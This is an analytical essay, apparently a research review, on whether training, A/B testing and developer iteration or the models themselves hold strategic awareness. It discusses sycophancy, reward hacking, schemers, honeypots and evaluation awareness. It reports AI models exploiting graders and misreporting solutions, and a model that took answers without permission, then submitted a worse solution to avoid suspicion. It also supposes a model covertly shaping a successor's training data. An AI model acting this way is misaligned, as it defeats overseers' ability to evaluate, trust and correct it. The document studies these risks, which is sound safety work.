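Nine of the ten figures rose, even though El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. The headline figure of 188.6% more disinformation is a rise from 1.66% to 4.79% of posts. Llama's disinformation on social media fell by more than a quarter, although its posts became more popular. The paper's summary pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, which makes the trade-off look clearer than it was, because the gain comes from the first training method and the rise from the second.

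El and Zou showed people pairs of product descriptions from the Llama sales experiment, and people preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%. The persuasive gain therefore carried over to humans, but it is less clear that the false claims caused it. In one example, the trained model described a watch case as soft, flexible silicone when the product description gave no material. That claim may have won customers, or it may have accompanied a livelier style that would have won them anyway. In Sober's terms, there was selection of false claims, but the experiment does not establish selection for them. El and Zou could test this by correcting the false claims and repeating the contests.

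Both studies trained on simulated people, and *PRISM-X* (2026) gives a reason to be cautious about this. It compared real and simulated users in conversations with language models and found that the simulated users were much more sycophantic, from their first reply onwards. In conversations with real users, sycophancy from either the user or the model predicted more sycophancy from the other at the next turn. When a simulated user became more sycophantic, the model tended to become less so. Simulations may therefore exaggerate how easily people are pleased and miss a way that sycophancy escalates in real conversations.

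*PushGen* (2025), an industry paper, describes a system that writes phone notifications, where celebrity names and specific numbers attract many more clicks. Its developers found that training the system on a click-based reward could amplify this preference until the notifications contained invented facts. For the time being, they used the reward only to choose between messages the system had already written.

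### How much an A/B test can select

An A/B test usually compares whole versions of a product. An update meant to fix one behaviour often changes several others, so the versions differ in ways nobody planned. If all the differences were random, repeated tests would be an evolutionary search for whatever keeps people coming back. The procedure also resembles reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 or 0, where developers adopt the change if it passes the test and keep the current version if it fails.

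On this argument, A/B tests can favour retention even if the developers only want to be useful. Making a model more helpful brings people back, but it is difficult. It may be easier to raise retention by having the model agree more, suggest another question at the end of every answer, or admit ignorance less often.

A major limitation of the argument is that a decision to keep or reject an update carries at most one bit of information, the amount in a yes-or-no answer when both answers are equally likely. If 90% of updates pass, the average falls to about 0.47 bits per decision. Even if the comparison draws on a billion conversations, they affect which version survives only through that decision.

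Comparing more versions at once yields more information per round of selection. Choosing the best of 16 gives log₂ 16 = 4 bits. A behaviour that occurs in one version in a million needs log₂ 1,000,000 ≈ 20 bits, so five such rounds would be enough in principle, since 16⁵ is a little over a million. But this works only if partial versions of the behaviour already bring users back. Suppose the behaviour has five parts, each new version has a 1 in 16 chance of adding the next part, and every added part brings more users back. Then a round of 16 versions contains the next part with probability 1 − (15/16)¹⁶, or about 64%, and the whole behaviour takes nearly eight rounds on average. If the parts have no effect until all five are present, selection can't favour partial versions. Five rounds are then 80 independent tries at a one-in-a-million chance, so the probability that they produce the behaviour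 is about 1 in 12,500.

The calculation also assumes that the test always identifies the best version. Large companies can come fairly close to this. In *SERM* (2026), an A/B test of a search system detected a gain of 0.0359% in the share of users still returning after 14 days, which is too small for anyone to notice in use. Smaller companies can't detect such small effects, so their choice of version depends largely on luck.

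In *SAGE*, Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026) provide unusually complete figures from Slingshot AI, a smaller company where most of them work. They ran eight rounds of A/B tests on Ash, a mental-health chatbot with real users. In each round, AI agents searched recent conversations for patterns associated with people returning the next day, then wrote new instructions for the chatbot. Clinicians reviewed the instructions, and one to three versions were tested for about 48 hours. The version with the best return rate replaced the old one if it had not become less safe or more sycophantic.

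Multiplying the measured gains gives a 29.4% rise in next-day returns. Because the winner of a noisy test is often partly lucky, Zhu and colleagues correct for luck and estimate a 13.2% rise, with a 95% range from 4.4% to 22.7%. Only two of the eight rounds were convincing on their own.

The company tested 19 new versions. Counting the option of keeping the old instructions each time, its choices add up to less than 14 bits, enough to single out at most one possibility in about 16,000. Noise reduces this much further, because the measurement error averaged about 3.1%, while the versions' true effects typically varied by about 1.9%. By the standard formula for a noisy measurement, ½ log₂(1 + 1.88²/3.05²), each test yielded roughly 0.23 bits about a version's true effect, or between four and five bits for all 19.

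Selection for retention did not simply make Ash more flattering. One of the two convincing winners included an instruction to be honest rather than agreeable, and the final instructions include respecting people's boundaries and not looking for hidden emotions behind practical problems. But another version, designed to be brief, had an acceptable return rate even though 13.8% of its messages were sycophantic, against 2.7% for the version then in use. The company excluded the brief version based on a separate check for sycophancy, a kind of check OpenAI lacked in April 2025.

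Ratings can have a much larger influence when developers train on them directly. A single rating carries at most one bit of information, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the GPT-4o update. If one in a thousand rated one answer each week, developers would have 500,000 ratings a week to train on. Many would be noisy or redundant, but together they would still contain far more information than a choice between a handful of versions. If OpenAI tested eight versions, choosing HH gave three bits. This is another reason to think that GPT-4o became flattering mostly through gradient descent rather than the A/B test.

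A few bits of selection can still have a large effect, because the versions that developers test are already highly structured. The number of bits needed depends on how rare a behaviour is among those versions, not among random programs. A language model has learned from an enormous amount of human writing, which contains plenty of flattery, salesmanship and emotional appeal. If one version in eight uses noticeably more flattery, three bits are enough to select it, because the model has already learned how to flatter. Barzdukas and colleagues' experiment with Alice and Bob illustrates the same point, since rewarding one part of an existing pattern brought the rest with it.

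Most of the ingenuity in such cases comes from whatever produced the versions. Zhu and colleagues note that their method is biased towards refining behaviour already present in the conversations, and that people have to supply any really new direction. Within that limit, their AI agents looked for reasons why people came back and wrote instructions based on them. The A/B test then ranked the resulting versions without those reasons as an input.

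## Developer iteration and the selection of models that understand

Training, user ratings and A/B tests mostly judge a model by its behaviour, so models with very different motives can survive if they behave alike. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (December 2025), the AI safety researchers Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris describe which motives such processes should favour. They propose that a pattern of computation gains influence over a model to the extent that the behaviour it produces causes the process to keep it. A pattern's influence is how much it affects what the model does. One could estimate this by disabling the pattern and measuring how much the probabilities of the model's actions change.

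### A coding agent's causal graph

Mallen and Shlegeris apply the rule to a coding agent that learns by reinforcement. Its reward for each task is the number of test cases its code passes plus a score from a reward model, a second network that rates the answer. They draw the causes and effects as a graph, which in words runs like this:

1. A pattern in the network affects the code that the agent writes.
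2. The code affects how many test cases pass and what score the reward model gives.
3. These two numbers add up to the reward.
4. The reward determines whether training strengthens the pattern, and so whether the pattern still has influence when the company deploys the agent.
5. Influence in deployment can lead to other things, such as long-run power.

The graph also has side branches, such as a log file where the training program might record each reward. Training doesn't use the log, so a pattern that aims for a high number there gains nothing directly from achieving it. But the pattern still does well if the agent can raise that number only by passing more tests. It would lose this advantage if the agent learned to edit the log. A motive can therefore succeed by aiming at something that is only correlated with being selected, and its success can depend on how capable the agent is.

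To predict how a pattern will fare, one works out what the agent would do under its influence and follows the consequences to step 4. The motive developers want, to write the code the user asked for, often scores slightly lower than an alternative. Suppose that each task has 20 test cases and one of them is wrong. Correct code passes 19, while code with a special exception for the faulty case passes all 20. If only the tests count, correct code earns a reward of 0.95 and code with the exception earns 1.0. In the round-by-round version of the replicator equation, the odds of writing the exception then grow tenfold in about 45 rounds.

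### Fitness-seekers, schemers and kludges

Three kinds of motive do as well as possible in this graph. A *fitness-seeker* aims to be selected, or to get something that comes just before selection, such as reward. A *schemer* seeks selection as a means to something that comes after it, such as a world full of paperclips. A *kludge* is a patchwork of narrower drives, such as making tests pass and pleasing the reward model, that together earn the full reward.

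All three would write the exception for the faulty test case, and their programs could be identical. The fitness-seeker writes it because it raises the reward. The schemer writes it because a lower reward might lead training to replace its motive, and then nobody would make the paperclips. The kludge writes it because it has a drive to make tests pass.

Kludges, fitness-seekers and schemers differ in how much the model has to understand. A kludge doesn't need to know what training is or what power brings, because training has already matched its drives to the reward. A fitness-seeker that wants reward needs situational awareness to work out what the grader (the person or program that scores its answers) rewards, but it could still know little about power. A schemer needs strategic awareness in Carlsmith's sense, because its plan depends on knowing that influence now will help it get what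 it wants later. The proposal to locate strategic awareness in the training and selection process rather than in the model therefore describes kludges well but schemers badly.

The differences start to matter after training. Mallen and Shlegeris expect a fitness-seeker to keep following whatever rewards or selects it locally, which makes it somewhat easier to control. A schemer will try to gain long-term power, because power is useful for almost any long-term goal. Kludges vary most, since some would behave much as they did in training, but others contain drives that would lead them to take over the world given the opportunity.

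Mallen and Shlegeris don't expect training to produce any of these motives in a pure form, because a model starts out imitating human text and selection never runs for long enough. A model may finish training without ever having tried a cheat that would have been rewarded. A single general motive may take up less of the network than many special ones, which favours fitness-seekers and schemers over kludges. Reasoning from a distant goal takes extra computation, which counts against schemers. A great many long-term goals would lead to scheming, which counts in schemers' favour, but the number of such goals is weak evidence without knowing how easily training finds them.

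### What repeated testing removes

Developers test a model, change the training, try again and decide which version to release, a process the discussion so far has left out. They can use evidence that did not affect the reward, including tests they kept out of training, the model's written reasoning, measurements of its internal states and their own experience of working with it. Mallen and Shlegeris say this puts unwanted motives in a double bind, because behaviour that earns reward in training may lead developers to reject the model.

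In one example, called an honest test, the developers make the model a credible offer of high reward for doing something harmful. A model that wants reward accepts, even if it knows that the developers will then try to remove this tendency. A schemer declines because it wants to reach deployment. An influence-seeker, which is a fitness-seeker that wants to keep its own influence rather than collect reward, also declines. The test therefore catches models that understand how to get reward, but misses those that also plan beyond it.

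Some invented numbers show how this changes the mix of models. Suppose that 1,000 possible models include 600 that mean well, 380 that want reward and 20 schemers. A test passes 95% of the well-meaning models, 10% of the reward-seekers and 80% of the schemers. After two independent rounds, about 542 well-meaning models, 4 reward-seekers and 13 schemers remain. The share of models with bad motives has dropped from 40% to 3%, so the testing was worth doing. But schemers, who were outnumbered 19 to 1 by reward-seekers, now outnumber them by more than 3 to 1. The schemers' share of all the models has barely moved, from 2% to 2.3%, and would keep rising in later rounds only if schemers passed more often than well-meaning models. That could happen, since a well-meaning model makes honest mistakes and a schemer has a special reason to look good.

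Schemers, though, have to distinguish real opportunities from honeypots, which are fake opportunities that developers plant to see what a model does. A schemer that falls for a honeypot gives itself away, and the developers retrain it or don't release it. Good honeypots therefore remove schemers with poor situational awareness first. This helps, but it leaves the ones that are better at recognising tests. Rewarding a model for using good methods rather than for getting good results reduces the pressure towards some dangerous motives. But according to Mallen and Shlegeris, it doesn't make scheming less successful, because a schemer will use whatever methods the developers reward.

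A model can also come to pass tests without wanting to be deployed. If developers keep adjusting the training until the evaluation results look good, they may teach the model to behave well in evaluations, much as Ofria's organisms evolved to stop copying themselves on his test inputs. Mallen and Shlegeris think this happened to some extent with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model from Anthropic. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that the rate at which this model remarked on being in a test rose from 20% to 80% during training.

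Choosing among a few finished models provides only a few bits of selection, but developers can also investigate why a model passed. They don't always act on what they find, as the GPT-4o update showed.

### Why selection may put understanding into the model

The main objection to locating strategic awareness in the selection process is that habits fail in situations they were not selected for. Suppose the coding agent has a separate habit for each kind of task it has met, and then gets a task that none of them fits because an unfamiliar grader scores how little memory the program uses. If the network also contains some understanding of how graders work, the agent can use it to earn a reward, and the update strengthens that understanding. The same thing happens on the next unfamiliar task. If there are 50 equally common kinds of task, only 2% of tasks strengthen a habit that suits one kind,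 but all of them can strengthen an understanding of graders. Mallen and Shlegeris compare this to how language models learn general patterns in text instead of memorising it.

The argument goes back to *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which calls something an optimizer if it searches through options for those that score well on an objective it represents internally. Training is an optimizer in this sense, and the paper calls it the *base optimizer*. The model it produces may or may not be one. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it doesn't search for ways to do so, because its designer did the searching. If a trained model does search for good actions, the paper calls it a *mesa-optimizer*, from a Greek word for "below".

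Their biological example is the difference between plants and humans. Evolution tuned the habits of plants directly, and plants carry them out without trying to achieve anything. Evolution gave humans brains that can do their own searching, so people can do things that none of their ancestors were selected for, such as building computers. People also have their own objectives, and some decide not to have children, which is a poor strategy in evolutionary terms.

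Hubinger and colleagues use a simple formula to show when training should favour internal search. They measure optimization in bits, one for each halving of the remaining options. Suppose that training can supply *P* bits in total, and that the model will face *N* situations that each call for completely different behaviour. If the model does *x* bits of searching itself in each situation, and building a model that can do this costs *f*(*x*) bits of training, each situation receives

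(*P* − *f*(*x*))/*N* + *x*

The training budget must be divided among all the situations, but the model can focus its own search entirely on the situation it is in. For example, suppose *P* is 10,000 and *f*(*x*) is *x*². With 10 situations, the best value of *x* is 5, and internal search adds almost nothing, since each situation gets 1,002.5 bits instead of 1,000. With 100 situations, the best value is 50, and each gets 125 bits instead of 100. With 1,000 situations, the best choice is to use the entire budget to build the search, and each gets 100 bits instead of 10.

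Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that this is a toy model. It exaggerates the advantage of search by assuming that a habit learned in one situation is useless in every other. They give a second reason to expect search. A general method for solving mazes takes less space to write down than every turn through a long maze, so training that prefers compact solutions may find the general method even if it uses only one maze.

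Other factors work against internal search. Gradient descent moves in small steps, so it can reach an internal search procedure only if partial versions already improve performance, and search may not help until many parts are working. A penalty on slow answers favours habits already worked out during training. Hubinger and colleagues also suggest that developers could make internal search less likely by training many systems for narrow tasks.

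A program can also search without strategic awareness, as AlphaGo does when it searches only the moves of a game. The objection applies to strategic awareness only if understanding people and what they control helps a model perform well in the varied situations. Hubinger and colleagues partly connect search and strategic awareness by suggesting that predicting people involves reasoning about how they plan, and that a model that can do this may reuse the same machinery for its own plans.

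### Evidence that training favours an understanding of graders

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether models learn to pursue the grader's approval. They stress that a model can consistently earn high reward without representing reward, and they call a model reward-seeking only to the extent that it represents the grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader wants. A reward-seeker and a model with the intended motive normally behave alike, so the researchers changed what the models believed.

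They did this by further training two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the automatic grader rewards finishing the task, while the leaders of OpenAI prefer honesty. In the other copy's documents, these preferences are reversed. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. If a model cares about the grader, the two copies should behave differently, each favoring what it believes the grader rewards.

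The researchers applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. An early version broke the promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, where the documents concerned style choices such as which quotation marks to use, the models also sided with the grader more as training progressed. Their preferences between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leaders, changed comparatively little.

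This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can give a model an understanding of the selection process. The evidence comes from one training run of a model without the safety training that a released product would get, and mostly from coding, where graders are especially easy to notice. Højmark and colleagues also compared the ordinary version of another model, gpt-oss-120b, with versions that others had trained to cheat on tests. The average shift towards the grader's preferences was 33 percentage points in the ordinary version and 86 in the cheating ones. So the shift depends on whether training rewards cheating, as well as on the amount of training.

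Højmark and colleagues report a result from Anthropic that bears even more directly on the objection. Researchers found that Claude Fable 5 represented the grader internally, and that its unspoken reasoning about graders grew over training. When they suppressed this representation, the model's behaviour changed and it earned less reward. Understanding the grader evidently helped the model score well, so gradient descent should strengthen that understanding.

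### Narrow training, human text and reflection

Defenders of relocation can reply that training may never be varied enough to require much understanding. Mallen and Shlegeris explain why patchworks fail in new situations, but they also think it highly plausible that a company uses only a handful of kinds of reward. One drive for each kind could then earn nearly all the available reward. A model built this way could remain a patchwork however long training lasted, and its strategy would come from selection rather than from its own reasoning. The results from o3 count against this for coding agents, but a model might reason about graders on programming tasks and still rely on simple habits of pleasing people in ordinary conversation.

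Models also get some of their understanding and motives from human writing rather than from selection. Much of the writing that a language model learns from concerns money, politics, war and office intrigue, so the model has a concept of power long before anyone rewards it for anything. This weakens the comparison with the opossum, whose display had to develop without any such concept. To produce strategic understanding, training only needs to connect knowledge the model already has to the choices it makes. Mallen and Shlegeris think the motives learned from human writing still influence current models substantially after reinforcement learning.

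A model's own reflection may also shape its motives, perhaps more than selection does once models can reason for long periods and remember their conclusions. If every running copy of a model could read from and write to a shared memory, for example, ideas that led copies to write them down again would spread, as customs do among people. Human culture has led monks to take vows of celibacy, which no account of Stone Age reproduction would have predicted. Mallen and Shlegeris consider current discussion of such processes in AI quite speculative. If these processes do become important, a model's motives could drift far from anything its training rewarded, and explaining them would require looking at what the model had thought about.

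### What models understood in late 2026

The evidence for situational awareness is strong. Li and colleagues showed 12 models records of conversations and coding sessions and asked whether each came from a test or real use. The models' AUROC scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. AUROC is roughly the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real interaction, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect sorting. In each of the three commercial model families, the newest model scored highest.

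The figures measure what models can do when asked, which Li and colleagues treat as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted. Some of the skill may also have little to do with recognizing tests. All the models rated real coding sessions by Claude Opus 4.5 as more like real use than other models' sessions, so they were partly responding to a style of writing.

The evidence on whether models act differently when they recognise a test is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study in which only 5 of 25 models complied noticeably more or less depending on the circumstances they inferred, and another which found that saying "this is a test" had a limited effect on what models did. But Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which a model assigned to find obscure facts on the web worked out which test it was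 taking and decrypted the answers. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model remarked on being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

The newest models seem to act on the distinction more often. In November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic had examined the model's internal states during simulated conversations designed to bring out bad behaviour. In 43% of these, it judged that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this affected a concrete choice, compared with 36%, 35% and 32% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company said little about whether this made the model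 behave better or worse, or by how much. This gap is serious because a test result needs a different correction in each case.

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tried to measure the effect in a single test environment that gave the model a chance to cheat. Adding one line, which told the model that it was in a benchmark of agent behaviour, cut Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%. The same line barely affected its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative. The line may also have worked partly as a hint that cheating was unwelcome, and a well-meaning model would take such a hint too. But Fable 5.2 still misreported some of its solutions and exploited weak graders about as often as another recent Claude model did, which suggests that it had become better at spotting obvious traps more than it had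 become honest.

This awareness can also defeat attempts to detect it. When Højmark and colleagues told models what a grader preferred, some treated the statement as a trap. One sided with the users because it thought the graders would reward that, so the test missed its reward-seeking. The researchers chose these examples because they were striking, but such cases led them to change the models' beliefs through training instead. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI similarly cautioned that not observing failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable across settings.

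Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 often recognised tests and reasoned about grading without saying so. Its internal states also indicated that when it took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, it was aware that they were transgressive. The relocation proposal describes such actions poorly, whatever their motive, because the model itself represented them as transgressive.

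There is much less evidence about strategic awareness. A model can know who is grading it and still make no plans about power. The closest case comes from a Claude Mythos system card that Højmark and colleagues cite. A model gained access to the correct answers without permission, then handed in a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Predicting how people would react and acting to avoid their attention is a small part of what a schemer would need to do, but the model did this within one task, and there is no sign that it wanted anything beyond a good result. Højmark and colleagues' method can't settle the matter for o3 either, because it detects that a model follows the grader but not whether the model wants approval for its own sake or as a way to gain influence later.

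### AI systems inside the outer loop

The contrast between a system that doesn't understand and a loop that selects it assumes that the two are separate. That assumption becomes harder to maintain as AI systems take over more of the developers' work. AI agents have already written the instructions that Slingshot AI tested on its chatbot's users, and the coding agents in *Darwin Gödel Machine* rewrote their own software. At the largest companies, models now help with the research that produces their successors. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the models, before their release, helping the company's engineers with software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible.

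*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI systems, that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. At 1.9, a year's progress takes a little over six months. The estimate doesn't show how many decisions people had handed over to AI. After testing Mythos 5.2 in September, METR (2026) thought the model probably couldn't fully automate the research, but wasn't certain. People therefore still take part in development and decide what to release. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic should nevertheless have treated the model as crossing one of the company's thresholds for dangerous autonomy.

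A model that writes training tasks for its successor, or grades its successor's answers, is part of the successor's outer loop, because its computation takes place outside the successor. If that model has strategic awareness, then part of the loop literally has strategic awareness. But the awareness is still in an AI system, so it is no longer reassuring that the understanding lies in the training process rather than in the AI being trained.

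Such a loop could also do things that selection alone cannot. Gradient descent cannot favour an action for its effects two years after training ends, but a model that chooses the training data can predict those effects and take them into account. For example, a model that screens examples for its successor, and wants the successor to share one of its habits, could leave out the examples that would train the habit away. The successor would then have the habit without understanding why. The reason for the habit would not be free-floating in Dennett's sense, because the older model had it in mind. This case is hypothetical, but it requires only a model with a motive of its own and a job that companies have good reasons to automate.

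The behavioural selection model would probably become less useful if AI systems supplied vast amounts of research labour. Mallen and Shlegeris expect that these systems may then shape their successors deliberately and in fine detail, in which case knowing what scores well would reveal little about the successors' motives. One would have to ask what the designers wanted, and many of the designers would be AI systems.

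The same overlap affects the checks that developers rely on. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes Claude's review of the company's assessment of the risks from its models. The report also lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. A second reader who knows the subject well is useful, and a model may notice errors that people miss. But if the reviewing model shares a blind spot or a motive with the models under review, its review is less independent than an outsider's.

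## A causal test for where the agency lies

Once AI systems help to train and grade their successors, it is hard to tell which part of the arrangement is acting strategically. One way to find out is to change the world and see which part changes its behaviour in response. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this idea to define an agent as a system that would change its policy, or rule for choosing actions, if those actions affected the world differently.

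For example, a firm sets its price to maximise profit, and would change it if it learned that customers had become more price-sensitive. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. The firm and the rock may both be ideally suited to an outcome, but only the firm behaves as it does because of that outcome.

### A mouse on ice

In the paper's main example, a mouse sits in the middle of a row of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability *p* = 0.75 and on the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

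*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

Choosing left gives the mouse only a 0.30 chance of reaching the cheese, so it should go right. If an experimenter lowers *q* to 0.1, the two chances swap, and a mouse that has learned of the change will go left. It should also go left if the cheese stays mostly on the right but the ice becomes so slippery that *p* falls to 0.25, because it will then usually slide the opposite way from the one it chose. If both changes happen together, right is best again. A small change may not alter the best choice. If *q* falls only to 0.8, going right still gives a chance of 0.65, so a mouse that keeps going right has not failed the test.

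Kenton and colleagues describe such experiments with two kinds of variable. Ordinary variables record what happens in one round: which way the mouse chose, where it ended up and whether it got the cheese. Each has a *mechanism variable*, which describes the rule that produces it. Here the mechanisms are the mouse's policy, the slipperiness of the ice and the odds of finding cheese on each side. The mouse can't know if the experimenter moves the cheese in a single round, but if she changes the odds for every round, it can learn from earlier rounds and change its policy. An agent is present when the policy responds in this way to a change in the consequences of its actions.

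The method also separates goals from means. If the experimenter gives the mouse cheese equally often wherever it ends up, the mouse has no reason to adjust to the ice, so its position must have mattered only as a way to get cheese. Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure identifies decisions and goals correctly under demanding assumptions. For example, every agent must always choose the best available policy, and the experimenter must be able to change any mechanism in a way that the agents can respond to.

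### Thermostats and frozen policies

If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the existing thermostat will still turn the heater on when the room is cold. The thermostat is therefore not an agent. But designers who knew about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with its design process counts as an agent.

Kenton and colleagues draw the same conclusion about reinforcement learning. A trained policy with frozen weights generally behaves the same way when the effects of its actions change, whereas training in the changed environment would have produced a different policy. The training process is therefore an agent, but the frozen policy generally is not. They conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

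This comes close to the proposal to relocate strategic awareness, but agency in this sense is much easier to have than strategic awareness. Even natural selection has it, because selection would have removed the opossum's death display if predators had been especially keen on corpses. In the comments on zac_kenton's forum post *Discovering Agents* (2022), which summarises the paper, co-author Tom Everitt makes a similar judgement about a spinal reflex. He describes it as reflecting "an agentic decision by evolution", because people who had evolved in a different world would have different reflexes. He contrasts this inherited agency with that of "proper agents", such as humans, who can adapt to a new environment without evolving again.

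### An actor and its critic

Many reinforcement learning systems pair a critic, which estimates rewards, with an actor, which picks the action the critic rates highest. Training adjusts the critic so its estimates match the actual rewards.

Suppose one action earns 0.7 and another earns 0.3, and then the two rewards swap. The actor will keep picking the first action until the critic's estimates reflect the new rewards. In a detailed description, the system therefore contains two agents, an actor that pursues high estimates and a critic that pursues accurate ones, and neither pursues reward. Kenton and colleagues also give a coarser description, equally correct, that leaves out the critic and has a single agent choosing actions for their reward.

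The actor and critic together choose actions because of the rewards that follow, so a diagram that treats only the critic as an agent is wrong, although it looks reasonable. Such a diagram makes the system seem to have no incentive to influence anything, because the critic's only goal is accuracy and, in the diagram, it does not achieve accuracy by changing the world. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano raised this case as a problem for analysing incentives with such diagrams.

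A similar mistake can occur with recommender systems. Everitt and colleagues suggested in 2021 that a recommender would be safer if it were rewarded for clicks predicted by a model of the user rather than for real clicks. Kenton and colleagues reply that this depends on where the user model came from. If developers fitted it to past behaviour, a change in how recommendations shift people's opinions would change the user model, and therefore what the system recommends. The recommender would be adapting to its own influence on people, even though the original diagram shows no incentive to influence them. The same could happen with a chatbot whose reward comes from a model of users' ratings.

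In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) prove that the coarser description of the actor and critic is legitimate, which Kenton and colleagues had not done. They show that it makes the same predictions as the detailed description when someone changes how the system or its environment works. They also prove that a group is not an agent, except in a trivial sense, if none of its parts adjusts to changes elsewhere and the coarser description keeps all the distinctions in the information those parts act on. Combining a frozen model with other fixed software therefore does not create an agent.

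### A chatbot that flatters

The test can be applied to a hypothetical chatbot that flatters its users. Suppose that 70% of flattered users return the next day, compared with 60% of other users, and that returning users bring the company influence. The company regularly trains new versions, some of which flatter less, and keeps the one with the highest return rate in an A/B test.

Now suppose that people grow tired of flattery, so that only 50% of flattered users return. The model in use has frozen weights and no information about the change, so it goes on flattering. But the next A/B test favours a plainer version. With 1,000 users in each group, the gap of 10 percentage points is about 4.5 times the standard error, so the test will almost always detect it. The loop of updates and tests has adapted to a change in how flattery affects retention, so the loop, rather than the frozen model,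 is the agent with respect to retention. The loop can adapt in this way only if the candidates include a plainer version.

Suppose instead that people still enjoy flattery, but returning users no longer bring the company any influence. The flattering version still wins by 70% to 60%, and the loop still keeps it. The mouse has no reason to adjust to the ice once its position stops mattering, and a loop directed at influence would likewise stop selecting for retention once retention no longer brought influence. This loop continues, so retention is its goal rather than a means to influence, even if the loop did produce some influence.

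The loop will stop favouring flattery only if someone changes the metric. A manager might do so after noticing that retention no longer brings influence, and then a larger system that includes the manager has adapted. Whether that system is a single agent is a separate question about group agency, but the change clearly depended on the manager's understanding. Even then, the goal was money rather than power if the manager would have kept the metric for as long as it made money. Competition might also eliminate companies that spend heavily on useless retention, without anyone understanding why, but this would probably take far longer than an A/B test.

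Finally, suppose that people do tire of flattery and the developers say so in the model's instructions. If the model stops flattering because of this information, the model itself passes the test, with no change to its weights. Kenton and colleagues count humans as agents partly because people would adapt if someone told them that their actions now had different consequences, and it seems fair to treat a language model the same way. The Causal Incentives Working Group's *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI* uses a scheme from Dennett that sorts agents by whether they adapt through evolution, experience, planning or learning from others. It places language models in the last group, partly because people can teach them things in a prompt.

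The model's reason for adapting may still be unclear. It might want users to return, or it might take the statement as a hint that the developers want less flattery. The developers could check by adding that they don't mind losing users. A model that wants to retain users would still stop flattering them, while one that only follows hints might not. To test for an interest in power, the developers could tell the model that retention no longer brings influence and see whether it tries less hard to retain users. A model that recognised the test might hide its response.

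Højmark and colleagues ran a similarly structured experiment with o3, in which they changed what the model believed about the grader and its behaviour changed to match. They changed these beliefs through further training, but the training documents described the grader and did not reward the model for breaking promises. So the model itself adapted to a change in how its actions would be graded.

### How the choice of variables affects the verdict

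Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on which variables a modeller includes. Suppose a designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer, aiming for correct readings. The method labels the blueprint as the decision if the model includes it. Otherwise, the method labels the thermometer as the decision, because a change in the temperature scale would have led to a different thermometer. Similarly, a description of a chatbot that leaves out its training can make the chatbot look like the agent when most of the adapting happens in training.

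*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that every judgement about agency depends on such choices, including the choice of what counts as adapting. A policy that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive in one sense, but it is also a fixed rule. When the chatbot reads about its users' tastes, the new information changes its policy if "policy" means how it treats users after reading its instructions, but not if it means the entire mapping from prompts to answers.

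The latter description is more useful for judging risk, because people who oversee a model need to know how it will act on new information. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) similarly distinguishes executing a policy from generating one. It describes a continuum from fixed procedures to systems that produce new policies as they run, and points out that nobody can check these new policies in advance because they do not exist yet. Checkers have to examine whatever generates them.

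Other critics doubt that the variables can be divided into ordinary ones and mechanisms in a principled way. In a comment on the forum post, Ryan Carey asks whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, and whether an ant fights because it represents a desire to save its queen. He suspects such questions have no objectively right answers. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox et al., 2024) shows that if one redraws the mouse example without labelling any variables as mechanisms, the method no longer finds an agent, although the causal facts are the same.

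Everitt replies to Carey that repetition provides a natural division, because the mechanisms are whatever stays in place from one round to the next. This works well for a chatbot that a company tests every few weeks, but it is less helpful for an event with no earlier rounds, such as an AI takeover.

### Predicting behaviour and measuring goals

Dennett's intentional stance is justified when it helps to predict behaviour. While flattery works, assuming that the frozen chatbot wants people to return predicts its behaviour very well. Kenton and colleagues' test is stricter because it also depends on what the chatbot would do if flattery stopped working. In that case, the assumption would give the wrong prediction.

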